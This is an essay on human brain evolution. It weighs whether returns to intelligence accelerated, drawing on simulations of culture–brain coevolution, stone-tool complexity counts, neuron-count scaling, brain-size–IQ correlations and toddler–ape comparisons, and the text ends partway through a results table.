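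In 2000 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that sexual selection favored intelligence because people came to prefer intelligent partners. Children of people who chose intelligent partners tend to inherit both the intelligence and the preference for it. As the preference spreads, intelligent people have more success in finding mates, which spreads both sets of genes further. This loop can accelerate for a time because the mating advantage keeps growing, until the trait's drawbacks stop it. But the process would work just as well for a bright tail, so this kind of acceleration would not be evidence that intelligence was becoming more useful. The theory is also hard to test, because skulls don't show whom people found attractive.

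In 2006 Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose simulated competition for mates. Males occasionally invent tricks that help them win mates, and other males can copy the tricks if they have enough memory and learning ability, both of which also have drawbacks. For a long time almost nothing changes. Then memory, learning ability and the number of tricks all rise together in what they call a "cognitive explosion". Competition for mates makes the tricks useful, but the growth speeds up because of culture. Markov and Markov point out that the growing stock of tricks drives the explosion, because a good memory is more useful when there is more to copy.

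### The loop between culture and brains

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated this kind of loop for useful knowledge in general. Each individual has a brain size and an amount of knowledge, which cannot exceed that size. A larger brain raises the risk of dying before reproducing, and knowledge lowers it. With no knowledge, the risk is 25 per cent for a brain of 50 units and 100 per cent for a brain of 100 units. Individuals can work things out alone, copy a parent, or copy other adults during a longer childhood.

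The simulations began with 50 groups of ten individuals who did not copy at all, and ran for 200,000 generations, or about five to six million years. When the loop took off, it went like this:

1. Larger-brained individuals worked out more for themselves, so there was more knowledge worth copying.
2. Good copiers then did better than those who learned alone.
3. Copying preserved knowledge, including lucky improvements, and groups that knew more could support more people.
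4. Larger groups offered more to learn, which favoured larger brains and longer childhoods.

Most simulated species never reached that point, because copying is useless when nobody knows much, so individual learners take over. Muthukrishna and colleagues identify several conditions for escaping this trap.

Copying has to be very accurate, because if each learner retains 85 per cent of what the teacher knows, five copies in a row leave only 44 per cent, unless learners pick the best teachers or make lucky errors. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, accuracy above about 85 per cent was enough for a take-off under a wide range of conditions if everyone copied from the outset, but it had to be close to 100 per cent if nobody did. They acknowledge that their set-up made it hard for copying to get started, which may exaggerate the threshold.

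Ancestors also have to be inventive enough to produce something worth copying, but not so good at learning alone that copying is pointless. Knowledge must greatly improve survival. The most knowledgeable individuals should have somewhat more children than others, but not nearly all the children. When a few individuals have most of the children, brains grow quickly at first through individual learning, but the population then loses the variation it needs to switch to copying and often dies out.

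The loop can also reverse. In species that depend on copying, large brains are an advantage only while there is a continuing supply of knowledge to copy, so selection favours smaller brains when copying becomes less accurate or knowledge becomes harder to access. Brains shrink for a while even when a species successfully switches to copying, because copiers can use others' discoveries without the brains needed to make them.

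Muthukrishna and colleagues left an important link out of their simulation. They set the accuracy of copying by hand for each run, so larger brains could not improve it. They suspect that accuracy would have risen if they had let it evolve, which would strengthen the loop, but they did not test this.

Studies of real species give the loop some support. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes cross-species comparison as the most common test of the theory. One such comparison, by Street and colleagues, covered 184 primate species. Markov and Markov cite it among studies showing that larger-brained primates copy more and live longer. In the simulated species that relied mainly on copying, brain size and group size correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. These patterns fit the loop, but they do not show that it occurred in hominins.

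### When the loop stalls

Markov and Markov built their simulation independently and looked more closely at what people learn. Individuals in the simulation invent or copy separate behaviours, called memes. "Machiavellian" memes increase a person's share of the group's food, hunting memes increase the group's share of the environment's food, and useless memes only waste energy. Remembering more memes requires a larger brain, and larger-brained children need more resources from their parents.

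At first, extra memory is a burden because there is nothing to remember. Eventually someone invents a trick simple enough for the best memories to hold, and the loop begins. Whether it begins depends on who benefits:

| What people can learn | No competition between groups | Strong competition between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellian tricks | Brains grow | Brains grow, but less |
| Hunting skills | The loop never starts | Brains grow a lot |
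| Both | Brains grow | Brains grow |

The table covers the simpler runs, which also allowed useless memes and let anyone with enough memory copy perfectly. Markov and Markov then made copying ability itself use up resources and let it evolve from zero. Under strong competition between groups, hunting skills still started the loop, but Machiavellian tricks no longer did. Once the loop started, copying ability rose to about 0.9 out of 1 and added about 27 units to a brain that had started at 20. Markov and Markov suggest that language played a similar part in human evolution, since it needs brain circuits that take a lot of resources but makes complicated ideas easier to pass on.

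Larger populations and longer lives also strengthened the loop. Doubling the lifespan raised the number of memes an average person knew from about 16 to about 36. Keeping and spreading ideas mattered more than inventing them. Tripling the rate of invention slightly reduced brain size.

In the simpler runs, the loop eventually had diminishing returns. Each extra unit of brain placed the same burden on parents, but people needed longer and longer to fill their memories and died before getting full use of them. Brains stopped growing when the benefit no longer exceeded the burden. They then shrank slightly, because small memes spread more easily than large ones and a culture of small memes needs less memory. Even so, people became more and more effective at what they had learned.

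Culture also slowed in these simulations, whereas human technology eventually sped up. Markov and Markov attribute the difference to their simplified memes, which cannot be improved or combined, so knowledge does not build on itself as it does in cumulative culture. The simulations may therefore underestimate how long the reward for learning would keep growing.

### Foraging, cooperation and competition

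In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner used a model to ask which mix of challenges would produce brains and bodies as heavy as those of humans. Simulated females divide energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain acquires skills, which bring in energy through four kinds of challenge: foraging alone, foraging with a partner, competing against another individual, and competing alongside a partner against another pair.

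The model best matched *Homo sapiens* when 60 per cent of the challenges people faced were solitary ecological ones, 30 per cent were cooperative, 10 per cent were competition between groups and almost none were competition between individuals. These shares don't measure how much each kind of challenge contributed to brain growth. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because a partner's skills can replace one's own. The best match for Neanderthals, who had larger brains, was 80 per cent ecological challenges and 20 per cent cooperative ones.

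In the simulation, competition between individuals set off arms races in brain size, but these did not produce stable human-sized brains because the energy demands were too high. This is evidence against rivalry as the main cause of brain growth. It is weaker evidence against sexual selection, because the simulated population consists entirely of females who reproduce without mating and so cannot compete for or choose mates.

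The model also needed an assumption about returns to skill. In every scenario, each extra unit of skill brings in less additional energy than the one before. The model best matches the smaller-brained species, including *Homo erectus*, when these returns fall steeply, and *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* when they fall gently. González-Forero suggests that cumulative culture could explain the change, since skilled people could keep learning from what others knew, but the model does not simulate culture. Human-sized brains therefore evolve in this model under diminishing returns to skill, as long as the returns do not diminish too fast.

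### Growth without direct selection for brains

González-Forero's 2024 version follows brain size over evolutionary time. In the run that ends with *Homo sapiens*, adult brain mass rises from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms and skill roughly doubles, even though selection never acts directly on brain size.

The reason is that the model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Selection therefore acts directly only on follicle number. Genes control how a growing body divides its energy among its tissues. When foraging is hard and returns to learning diminish slowly, mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life, so selection for more follicles also enlarges the brain. When González-Forero sets the genetic link between brain size and follicle number to zero,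 brain size does not evolve.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call human brain size a by-product in this model, although brains are still useful in it. A brain built in childhood holds skills that bring in energy in adulthood, and that energy supports reproduction. The researchers also acknowledge that the lack of direct selection follows from the model's assumptions about survival and fertility. If cleverer individuals in the model were also better at avoiding predators, selection would act on their skill directly. The result means we can't infer from the growth of brains alone that selection favoured brain size for its own sake.

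The model does not reproduce the timing well. If each step represents 11,500 years, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles assume for illustration, simulated *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthal brains reach full size within about 1.1 million years, much earlier than in the fossil record. This may be partly because González-Forero changes the conditions all at once, while real conditions probably changed gradually. As it stands, the model produces an early burst followed by a plateau, not growth that speeds up towards the end.

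### More food or a bigger share?

The two simulations of culture show why we cannot tell from a curve of brain size whether intelligence was becoming more useful. In Markov and Markov's simulation, the environment supplies at most 3,000 units of food a year. Machiavellian tricks redistribute food within a group. Once the population has grown to its limit, hunting skills only redistribute food between groups. Runaway brain growth can therefore happen while the total food supply stays the same and any extra food one individual gets is lost by others.

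In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, knowledge raises the number of people the land can support. If a group's average knowledge rises from 1 unit to 10, the land can support 110 people instead of 20. Brain growth in this simulation reflects a real increase in what people can get from their surroundings. Skulls from the two simulated worlds could look alike, but population sizes would differ greatly.

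Of these mechanisms, culture is the most plausible source of acceleration, because each addition to shared knowledge can make the next addition to the brain more valuable. But the increasing demands of larger brains and the shortness of life eventually limit this process, so brain growth should speed up and then slow down. The accelerating trends reported by Miller and colleagues and Püschel and colleagues would fit the speeding-up phase. The models can't be used to predict when that phase should have occurred. Markov and Markov, for example, deliberately made evolution fast enough to finish within 70,000 simulated years.

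## Did toolmaking advance in step with brain size?

If culture and brains drove each other's growth, toolmaking should have become more complex as brains grew. Stone tools are the best available evidence because stone survives, and the record spans 3.3 million years. Tools did become more complex, but most of the change came late. Nearly 60 per cent of the increase in brain size had already happened when toolmaking first clearly exceeded what an untrained person can work out alone.

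### The sequence of techniques

A stone toolmaker, or knapper, strikes sharp flakes off a block of stone called a core. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old. By about 2.6 million years ago hominins were making the simple flakes and cores that archaeologists call Oldowan. By 1.6 million years ago they were also flaking stones on both faces to make hand axes, the typical tools of the Acheulean tradition.

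Prepared cores and composite tools followed between roughly 500,000 and 300,000 years ago. To prepare a core, a toolmaker shapes the stone's surface so that a single blow releases a flake of a planned form. The best-known version is the Levallois technique. A composite tool joins separate parts, such as a stone point, a wooden shaft and the glue or binding that holds them together.

Muller and Clarkson (2016), in *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates*, reject archaeologists' earlier view that these techniques form a ladder with blades (long, narrow flakes) near the top. Blades are much older than the period in which they supposedly first appeared, *Homo sapiens* was not the only species to make them, and in many regions they appear and then disappear.

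The dates of the oldest known tools are only a rough guide to when toolmaking began, since older tools were probably made. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the dates of known sites to estimate that the Oldowan began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. With Lomekwi 3 included, the estimate for the start of all deliberate flaking is 3.89 million years ago, when hominin brains were about the size of a chimpanzee's. Proffitt, Reeves and Bandini (2026) explain in *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* that the evidence for anything earlier is indirect. Chimpanzees and humans both use tools, so the simplest assumption is that their common ancestor did too.

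Hominins may never have stopped making stone tools once they had started. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for a gap in the dates of African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that toolmaking had died out, and found none. But *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that individuals could have worked out the early techniques without being taught. If so, hominins could have forgotten and reinvented them many times without leaving a visible gap.

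### Counting the steps

The most direct measure of a tool's complexity is the number of steps needed to make it. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted these steps in published descriptions of stone tools spanning 3.3 million years, to learn when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture. Cumulative culture is knowledge built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone.

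Paige compares the steps to those in a recipe. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives two examples from the study. A 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps, while a finely made blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, took 19.

Paige and Perreault then estimated how many steps are possible without cumulative culture. They used three baselines: the stone tools of chimpanzees and other primates, attempts by modern people with no knapping experience, and experiments in which stones were struck at random. These usually involved one to six steps.

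The table lists their results alongside brain size. The starting brain size is typical of *Australopithecus*, and the rest are averages from Lee and Wolpoff's list of skulls.

| Period (years ago) | Steps | Average cranial capacity, from start to end (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 2 to 4 | about 450 to 720 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | about 720 to 1,050 |
| Since 600,000 | 5 to about 18 | about 1,050 to 1,460 |

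Tools were not significantly more complex than the baselines until after about 600,000 years ago. By 300,000 years ago, some took twice as many steps as the tools chimpanzees use to crack nuts.

If cumulative culture began about 600,000 years ago, it can't have driven brain growth from the beginning, because brains had already grown from 450 to 1,050 cubic centimetres. Simpler kinds of copying might explain that earlier growth, and so might diet. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) suggests that early hominins used tools to obtain meat and marrow, which changed their brains and lifespans and set the stage for cumulative culture. The theory that culture drove brain growth fits the later growth better, since Gingerich's last growth phase begins about 700,000 years ago and the species in which Püschel and colleagues found the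 fastest growth all lived after that.

### How firm is the date?

Part of the late rise may come from sample size. Archaeologists have found far more recent sites than ancient ones, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complex tool, so the maximum could rise even if typical tools stayed the same. But toolmaking itself must also have changed, because the minimum rose from two steps to four and then five, even though a larger sample should include simpler tools as well.

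The baselines may also overstate what early hominins could invent on their own. An inexperienced knapper today has a modern brain and may be able to invent more than *Homo erectus* could. If so, hominins might have depended on inherited knowledge long before their toolmaking exceeded six steps.

An earlier analysis, Paige's doctoral dissertation *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), gave an older date. Paige compared 1,197 assemblages, or sets of tools found together, and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago, because some techniques were already so complex that random flaking was unlikely to have produced them. Paige also looked for a point when technology began to accumulate faster. The best candidates fell within the last million years, but Paige warned that this result probably depended on uncertain site dates, measurement errors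 and the surplus of recent sites. It is safest to treat 600,000 years ago as the latest likely date for the start of cumulative culture, as Paige and Perreault do.

Learning experiments point to a similar period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites studies in which modern people tried to learn to make different kinds of stone tool. Many late Acheulean tools were difficult or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching, and fixing stone to a handle was also extremely hard to learn by watching. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of the site of Jaljulia in Israel, describes hand axes from which knappers had struck one further, preferred flake. The study interprets this as one technique building on another.

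### Getting more edge from the same stone

A toolmaking method with more steps is not necessarily better. Muller and Clarkson measured something closer to usefulness than the number of steps, the length of sharp edge a knapper gets from each gram of stone. An expert and an intermediate knapper used eight techniques on 44 cores of the same Texan flint. They produced 5,930 flakes longer than 2 centimetres, with 614 metres of cutting edge in total.

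| Technique | How it works | Cutting edge per gram of core (millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | hitting a small core on an anvil | 10.4 |
| Multiplatform | striking wherever there is a suitable surface | 16.9 |
| Discoidal | striking around the rim of a disc-shaped core | 17.7 |
| Small biface | thinning a piece on both faces | 19.4 |
| Levallois | preparing the core's surface first | 21.8 |
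| Prismatic blade | striking long flakes along ridges | 22.5 |
| Punch blade | hitting a punch placed on the core | 23.0 |
| Pressure blade | pressing blades off instead of striking them | 25.9 |

When Muller and Clarkson grouped the techniques by age, the Oldowan ones averaged 16 millimetres of cutting edge per gram. Those that first appeared in the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*, averaged 21, and later ones averaged 24. Only the first increase was statistically significant, though the latest group contained just six cores.

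Efficiency therefore rose by about half over the whole sequence, while brain size tripled and the largest number of steps more than quadrupled. The experiment can't show exactly when efficiency rose, because its bifaces were modeled on small, late ones rather than early hand axes. That leaves more than a million years of Acheulean toolmaking almost untested.

Excavated tools show less steady progress. *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (Kadowaki, Wakano et al., 2024) reports measurements of more than 5,000 stone pieces from five rock shelters in southern Jordan. When blades became common there at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, the length of cutting edge per gram of stone fell because the early blades were wide and thick. It rose sharply only later, when knappers switched to much smaller blades. Kadowaki and colleagues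 warn against reading the fall as a step backwards, since people can resharpen a large blade many times.

In *Two million years of flaking stone and the evolutionary efficiency of stone tool technology*, Režek, Dibble and colleagues (2018) studied more than 19,000 flakes from 81 assemblages. They found that production of sharp edges increased over time and then became more variable. They also concluded that hominins benefited from how they used stone in particular surroundings, not from advanced techniques as such.

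None of these numbers measures returns to intelligence directly. A tool that takes twice as many steps to make does not necessarily bring in twice as much food, and a hunter with plenty of flint gains little from saving it.

### Two mismatches with the brain curve

Between about 1.7 million and 650,000 years ago, the average brain in Lee and Wolpoff's list grew by 46 per cent, while toolmaking stayed at four to seven steps. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes this as the normal pattern, in which technology changed little for hundreds of thousands of years after each innovation, and sometimes for more than a million. *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* makes the stronger claim that there was a "total disconnect" between new kinds of hominin and new kinds of stone tool. Its main example is *Homo heidelbergensis*, which appeared about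 600,000 years ago but seems to have begun building shelters and keeping regular hearths about 200,000 years later.

"Total" is too strong if Paige and Perreault are right, because their count begins to climb at about the time *Homo heidelbergensis* appeared. The size of the mismatch also depends on which account of brain growth is correct. Du and colleagues found steady growth through this period, which makes the lack of change in tools puzzling. Gingerich found little brain growth between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, which would mean that brains and tools both changed little before advancing at about the same time.

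Even if brains did grow steadily, the extra tissue could have been useful without adding steps to stone toolmaking. For example, it could have helped hominins find food, manage rivals or work wood.

The later mismatch is harder to explain away. Many new behaviours spread only after brains reached roughly their modern size, between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. People in Africa were mixing ochre into pigments and piercing shells for ornaments by about 100,000 years ago. They were engraving geometric patterns at Blombos Cave in South Africa by about 80,000 years ago, and hardening stone with fire at nearby Pinnacle Point by 72,000 years ago. Blades made with punch and pressure techniques came later still. Larger brains can't account for these behaviours, although changes in brain organisation might.

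Comparisons between species also weaken the link with size. Neanderthal tools took between nine and 13 steps to make, and Scientific American reports that Neanderthals' Levallois points were more complex than the blades *Homo sapiens* was making at the time. This is unsurprising, since the two species had brains of similar size. *Homo naledi*, whose brain was less than half the size of ours, would be a more striking case. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* interprets remains in a South African cave system as evidence that the species dealt deliberately with its dead. Other researchers dispute this interpretation, so it is still weak evidence.

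### A revolution or a patchwork?

For a long time, most archaeologists believed that modern behaviour appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. Some attributed it to a change in the brain that did not affect its size. If they were right, a small biological change led to a great deal of invention, which would be a strong example of accelerating returns.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this view in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They argued that blades, pigments, bone tools and long-distance exchange appeared in Africa at different places and times, tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. In their account, the change looked revolutionary in Europe only because *Homo sapiens* arrived there late, with much of this behaviour already in place.

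Later finds also undermined the idea that symbolic behaviour belonged to one species. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* reports that João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico point to pigments, perforated beads and burials associated with Neanderthals. Others, including Christopher Henshilwood and Curtis Marean, still regard symbolic behaviour as crucial to what made modern humans distinctive.

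Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and rejected both a sudden revolution and a smooth, continent-wide build-up. Innovations appeared in some regions and not others, lasted for different lengths of time, and often led to nothing further. Scerri and Will see no direct connection between this pattern and a change in the brain. They think people with similar mental abilities behaved differently because their populations differed in size, structure and contact with one another.

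Scerri and Will also argue that these populations took many millennia to reach the "critical mass" needed for the ratchet effect, in which each generation keeps earlier improvements and adds to them. This can be true alongside Paige and Perreault's seemingly much earlier date of 600,000 years ago, because a group can preserve a ten-step recipe for thousands of years without adding an eleventh step. Scerri and Will are looking for continuing accumulation, which is what matters for accelerating growth.

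The patchwork view is better supported at present, because a single change in the brain should not have made toolmaking advance at such different times in different geographic regions. This view does not rule out slower changes in brain organisation over the same period.

### Why recent inventions are easier to find

Known inventions become more frequent towards the present, but they would do so even if people had always invented at the same rate, because older evidence has had more time to disappear. Suppose hominins made eight inventions in each of several periods, and half of the remaining evidence disappeared every 200,000 years. Archaeologists would find four of the eight inventions made 200,000 years ago, two of those made 400,000 years ago and one of those made 600,000 years ago. The number found would grow exponentially towards the present, doubling every 200,000 years.

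Lost evidence can make inventions look more recent than they were. Wood, fibre, skin and glue rot, so only the stone point of a spear survives. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have involved cumulative culture more than 600,000 years ago without leaving a trace. Erosion destroys old sites, and rising seas have covered former coasts. When people kept using an invention for a long time, archaeologists may find only later examples and date it too late.

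More precise dating also makes recent change look more abrupt. Radiocarbon dating works for sites up to about 50,000 years old and can often date them to within a few centuries. For much older sites, the error may be tens of thousands of years. Ten inventions made within 5,000 years would look like a burst if they were recent, but could look like slow progress if they were 800,000 years old.

Step counts suffer less from these problems than lists of inventions do, because stone does not rot and the scars on a tool and its waste flakes preserve much of the sequence of steps used to make it. But the counts omit everything hominins made from other materials. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that none of the datasets then available, including an earlier count of steps in stone toolmaking, was adequate for testing whether technology generally becomes more complex.

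### Faster invention with the same brains

Some of the late rise in invention is probably real. That still would not show that brains were improving, because culture can speed up its own growth. Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, asked what it takes to produce the exponential growth that appears in historical counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries. A simplified version of their argument fits in one equation:

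dx/dt = g + h·x − l·x

Here x is the number of things a population knows how to do. In each period, people make g inventions unaided, each existing invention prompts h more, and people forget a share l of what they know. If h is zero, knowledge stops growing when losses equal inventions. With g at 2 and l at 0.1, for example, it levels off at 20. Better teaching lowers l, but with h still at zero, growth would only be linear even if nobody forgot anything. Knowledge grows exponentially only when h is larger than l, which means that existing culture prompts new inventions faster than people forget old ones.

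In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) simulated how inventions arise. In their model, a rare "lucky leap" produces something fundamentally new, such as a fishing net. This leads to a toolkit of related inventions, such as weights to sink the net. People can also combine the new tool with older ones. The chance of a leap per person and the population size both stay constant.

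The table shows how much these differences matter. It assumes that each leap prompts ten toolkit inventions, that every combination is useful, and that people find all of them at once and forget none.

| Lucky leaps so far | Leaps only | Leaps and toolkits | Leaps and pairs of leaps | Leaps combined with everything already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 3 | 3 |
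| 5 | 5 | 55 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 55 | 1,023 |

In Kolodny and colleagues' model, toolkits produce the stepwise pattern that archaeologists often describe, with long waits between bursts of new tools, but average growth is still linear. Combining tools in pairs gives faster growth, and unrestricted combination gives exponential growth because each leap roughly doubles the total. If some combinations also count as new leaps, growth is sometimes faster than exponential, corresponding to an exponent b above 1 in the growth equation.

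In most simulation runs where tools could be forgotten at random, the number of tools eventually levelled off. Losing a major tool also meant losing everything that depended on it. When the environment changed very rarely, people built up specialised tools and then lost most of them in a crash, whereas frequent changes favoured tools that worked everywhere.

Long standstills and sudden bursts in toolmaking are therefore poor evidence of changes in the brain, since both can occur while mental abilities stay fixed. But the model can produce almost any pattern from a straight line to explosive growth, depending on the rates chosen, so a match with the stone-tool record does not show that it has the right causes.

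Later work suggests that the largest upheavals need more than a lucky leap. *Game-Changing Innovations* proposes that some inventions alter the conditions for further invention, again without a change in the brain. *Greater than the sum of its parts* extends the 2015 model to several populations and finds that more contact between them can set off large bursts of innovation, which fits Scerri and Will's account of Africa.

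The difficulty of learning may eventually limit this growth. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* modifies an earlier model, in which culture grows without end, by assuming that knowledge gets harder to learn as it becomes more complex. Growth then slows and stops at a fixed level, because each generation uses up its effort learning what its elders knew. The modified model is also incomplete, since it never produces the early exponential rise seen in real cultures.

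## How much of human success comes from bigger brains, and how much from shared knowledge?

If invention can speed up while brains stay the same, human achievements are a poor measure of what a bigger brain can do. There are about 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and people have landed on the Moon. But brain size is only one of many differences between the two species. Human brains are also organised differently, and humans have language, a far larger population, and knowledge inherited from earlier generations.

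### Why the credit is hard to divide

Yudkowsky compares the problem to a portfolio of stocks and bonds that earned 20 per cent last year. The more the stocks earned, the less the bonds can have earned. Likewise, the more of human success we credit to writing and large numbers of people, the less we can credit to larger brains and better brain organisation.

That reasoning works if the advantages add together, but they probably multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human brains make each person twice as inventive as a chimpanzee, that sharing knowledge makes each invention five times as useful, and that a larger population multiplies the total by ten. The combined difference is a hundredfold. Without the better brains it would be fiftyfold, so brains seem to account for half of it. By the same test, sharing accounts for 80 per cent and population for 90 per cent. These percentages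 add up to 220, so they can't be shares of one total. The causes also increase each other, since knowledge helps feed more people and more people make more discoveries.

A few cases come close to separating the effects of brains and culture. In 1947 the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much like a child. After years of training, Viki could say about four words. Speech is an unfair test because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices. But apes trained to use signs or symbols have also stopped far short of human language, so growing up among people is not enough to acquire it without a human brain.

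A human brain is not enough to survive without the right knowledge. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long found plenty to eat. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but probably did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe as a staple.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The best case for individual ability starts with the number of neurons, and brain size is an unreliable guide to this number across different kinds of mammal. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reviews counts made by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform mixture and counting the cells in samples. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much, because the neurons are also larger. Among primates, neurons stay about the same size, so a brain with ten times as many weighs only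 about 11 times as much.

These rules predict what a rodent or primate brain of human size would contain:

| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

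Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have. By the same rule, a 400-gram brain, about the size of a chimpanzee's, should have roughly 27 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. On this view, hominins needed only more of the usual primate brain tissue.

The total number of neurons can't explain human success by itself. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex alone.

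Counting neurons in the cortex may therefore be a better measure, but it has exceptions too. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as a person. They used a different counting method, so the comparison is rough. Pilot whales also have no hands and can't light fires, which would limit what they could build no matter how intelligent they were.

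Researchers disagree about how much the organisation of the human brain changed as it grew. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites early-twentieth-century measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But a team led by Mariana Gabi found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons in human evolution, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). Gabi's result does not rule out important changes in organisation, because equal shares of neurons could still be connected differently.

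Neuron counts also don't measure how much thinking ability each extra neuron adds. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that there may be thresholds. If so, tripling an already large brain would add much more ability than tripling a small one. That would be a clear case of accelerating cognitive returns, but the idea is a conjecture, and the review includes no data to test it.

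### Brain size and test scores among living people

Comparing living people gives a direct but limited measure of how brain volume relates to intelligence. The measured link has generally weakened as samples have grown. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, trace its history and add a sample of their own, following an analysis plan they announced in advance and controlling for height, age, sex, social position and genetic ancestry. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, and Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, used large samples of middle-aged and older adults, mostly from the same British health study.

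| Source | Number of people | Correlation with test scores |
|---|---|---|
| First brain-scan study, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 |
| Combined studies, 2003 | 858 | 0.37 |
| Combined studies, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.29 |
| Combined studies, 2015 | 8,036 | 0.24 |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 |
| Cox and colleagues | 18,426 | 0.28 |
| Moodie and colleagues (volume of the cortex only) | 38,379 | 0.18 |

Better tests tend to give higher correlations. Nave and colleagues relied mainly on 13 questions that people had two minutes to answer, while Cox and colleagues combined four different tests. Even so, a correlation of 0.28 means that brain volume accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in test scores. The correlation with years of schooling is weaker. Nave and colleagues put it at 0.12, which accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the variation.

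Part of the link may come from upbringing, since a healthier childhood could improve both brain growth and test scores. Comparing siblings removes many such differences. A small study from 2000 found no significant link within families. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used larger samples and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.18. Larger brains therefore probably raise scores, but only slightly.

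The average effect is also small in practical terms. The figures in Cox and colleagues' paper imply that brain volume typically varies by about 90 cubic centimetres among people of the same sex. People whose brains are that much larger than average would score about 4 IQ points higher on average. At the same rate, the 900 cubic centimetres that hominins gained would add about 40 points. That would put *Australopithecus* within the range of living people, which is hardly believable. Either extra brain volume mattered much more in evolution than it does between people today, or changes other than size accounted for much of the increase in intelligence.

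The line predicts poorly even within our own species. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the line predicts that men should score almost 6 points higher. Cox and colleagues cite studies that find little or no average difference. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, suggests that other features of brain structure and connection compensate for the difference in size. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying the rules that hold across species to differences between people.

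Yudkowsky points out that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than most scientists without having a brain twice the normal size. He also argues that a brain 25 per cent larger than average can't be enough for superhuman intelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

### Toddlers against apes

If larger brains made humans better at every kind of thinking, young children should outperform apes on all of them. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children could talk but had not yet learned to read or gone to school.

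Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward when its container moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture or working out what someone was trying to do.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, share correct | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
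| Social tasks, share correct | about 74% | 33 to 36% | 33 to 36% |

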